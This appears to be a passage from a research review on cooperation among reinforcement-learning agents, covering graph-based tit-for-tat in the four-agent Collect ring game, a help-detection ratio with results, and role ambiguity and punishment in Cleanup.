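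Their game, Collect, puts four agents in separate rooms where coins of four colours appear, one colour for each agent. When an agent picks up a coin, the coin's owner gets 2 points, and the agent loses 1 if the coin isn't its own. The designer chooses which colours appear in which room. In the circular version, A's room contains only B's coins, B's room only C's, C's only D's, and D's only A's. If A plays ordinary tit-for-tat with B, A stops helping B because B never helps A, although B has no way to do so.

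Le Gléau and colleagues extended amTFT's approach of switching between trained policies. Before play, each agent trains a separate policy for each set of agents it might help, using their summed rewards. During play, the agent proceeds as follows:

1. It estimates a graph of who could usefully help whom, and another of who is currently helping whom.
2. It adjusts how much it is willing to give each agent according to how much that agent gives to anyone.
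3. It adjusts its own total effort according to how much help it receives.
4. It treats the links as pipes with limited capacity and calculates the largest flow of help that can leave it and return to it.
5. It chooses a policy that sends help along those links, and repeats the choice every five steps.

If D stops helping A, C sees that D gives nothing and stops helping D. C was not the victim, but its refusal punishes D because D needs help only from C. In a pure ring, all cooperation then stops, since no route avoids D. If the game also allows a smaller ring of A, B and C, the flow calculation can find it and leave D out.

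The agent detects whether player *i* is helping player *j* with this ratio, counting negative values as zero:

help from *i* to *j* = (Q_ij − Q_ii) / (V_ij − V_ii)

Q_ij is the expected total reward of *i* and *j* together after *i*'s actual move, if *i* then follows its policy of helping *j*. Q_ii is *i*'s own expected reward after the same move, if *i* then plays selfishly. V_ij and V_ii are the same two expected rewards before the move. The agent averages the ratio over time, giving each new value a weight of 10%.

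The table shows results for the circular version. Welfare is the four agents' combined reward per step. Safety and IncentC mean nearly the same as in two-player games. All figures are multiplied by 100, and the last two rows come from a separate experiment.

| Strategy | Welfare | Safety | IncentC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selfish | 2.1 | −1.0 | −15.5 |
| Always helps | 67.8 | −15.2 | −17.8 |
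| Tit-for-tat without a graph | 5.8 | −1.2 | −18.0 |
| Graph-based tit-for-tat | 65.3 | −0.4 | 18.8 |
| Graph-based, told who is helping whom | 64.9 | 0.3 | 14.5 |
| Graph-based, detecting it | 57.9 | −14.1 | −16.0 |

When the agents formed two pairs whose members could help each other directly, ordinary tit-for-tat did almost as well as the graph-based version (welfare of 64.1 against 67.1). In the ring, only the graph-based version was both cooperative and safe, but this depended on giving it the graph (last row). An agent that had to detect cooperation itself scored much like an unconditional helper and was nearly as easy to exploit.

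The detection rule probably explains much of this. If V_ij is 30 and V_ii is 10, picking up the other agent's coin leaves Q_ij at 30 and lowers Q_ii to 9, which gives a ratio of 21/20, or 1.05. Ignoring the coin lowers Q_ij to 29 and leaves Q_ii at 10, which gives a ratio of 0.95. Both ratios are close to 1 because one move hardly changes a forecast that assumes help from the next step onwards. An amTFT debit uses the same small differences, but adds them up without dividing by the value of the whole game.

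The method also requires agents to see the whole game and every action, and the number of policies to train doubles with each additional agent.

A ring also becomes harder to sustain as it grows. *Clustering in Large Networks Does Not Promote Upstream Reciprocity* describes another model by Boyd and Richerson, in which players who receive help pass it on to the next player and a single defector ends every chain. If each player passes help on 90% of the time, a favour gets back to the first giver 73% of the time in a ring of four, but only 14% in a ring of twenty. With Collect's cost of 1 and benefit of 2, the giver's expected benefit from the first trip round exceeds the cost only in rings of up to seven. The graph-based agent watches every link, so it does not have to wait for help to come round.

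### Division of labour in Cleanup

Each agent in a circular game has a definite way to cooperate, but in Cleanup the total reward does not determine who cleans and who eats. If a group of five does best with two cleaners, there are ten equally good ways to choose them.

Suppose each of five agents comes from a separate training run and keeps the role it learned there. If each has a 40% chance of being a cleaner, the group has exactly two cleaners only 35% of the time. It has none or one 34% of the time and three or more 32% of the time. The agents can therefore fail as a group even though each follows a fully cooperative policy.

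The same ambiguity makes it hard to judge whether an individual is cooperating. If an amTFT agent expects players 1 and 2 to clean but players 2 and 3 clean instead, it will treat player 1 as a defector and player 3 as generous, although the river stays just as clean.

An agent could instead check whether enough players are cleaning, and so accept any workable division of labour. But when only one player cleans, the agent cannot tell from this check which of the other four should have been the second cleaner, and each of them gains by leaving it to the rest. Expecting everyone to take turns would give each player a definite duty, which in this example is to clean two fifths of the time. An agent would then have to watch long enough to distinguish a player whose turn has not come from one that never cleans, and its partners would have to share the convention.

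Punishment also has to avoid stopping work that the group needs. Zapping a cleaner removes its labour, as may have happened in Morri and colleagues' CleanUp-Lite, and refusing to clean punishes every eater at once.

Outside direct reciprocity, third parties can respond to an agent based on its reputation. In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to manage its reputation in a donation game. They also describe a 2023 method by Yaman and colleagues in which agents' sanctions redistribute reward, discouraging antisocial roles and rewarding useful ones that bring no reward by themselves. In Cleanup, such a scheme could reward agents for cleaning the river, so that cleaners would not have to wait for the eaters to take a turn.
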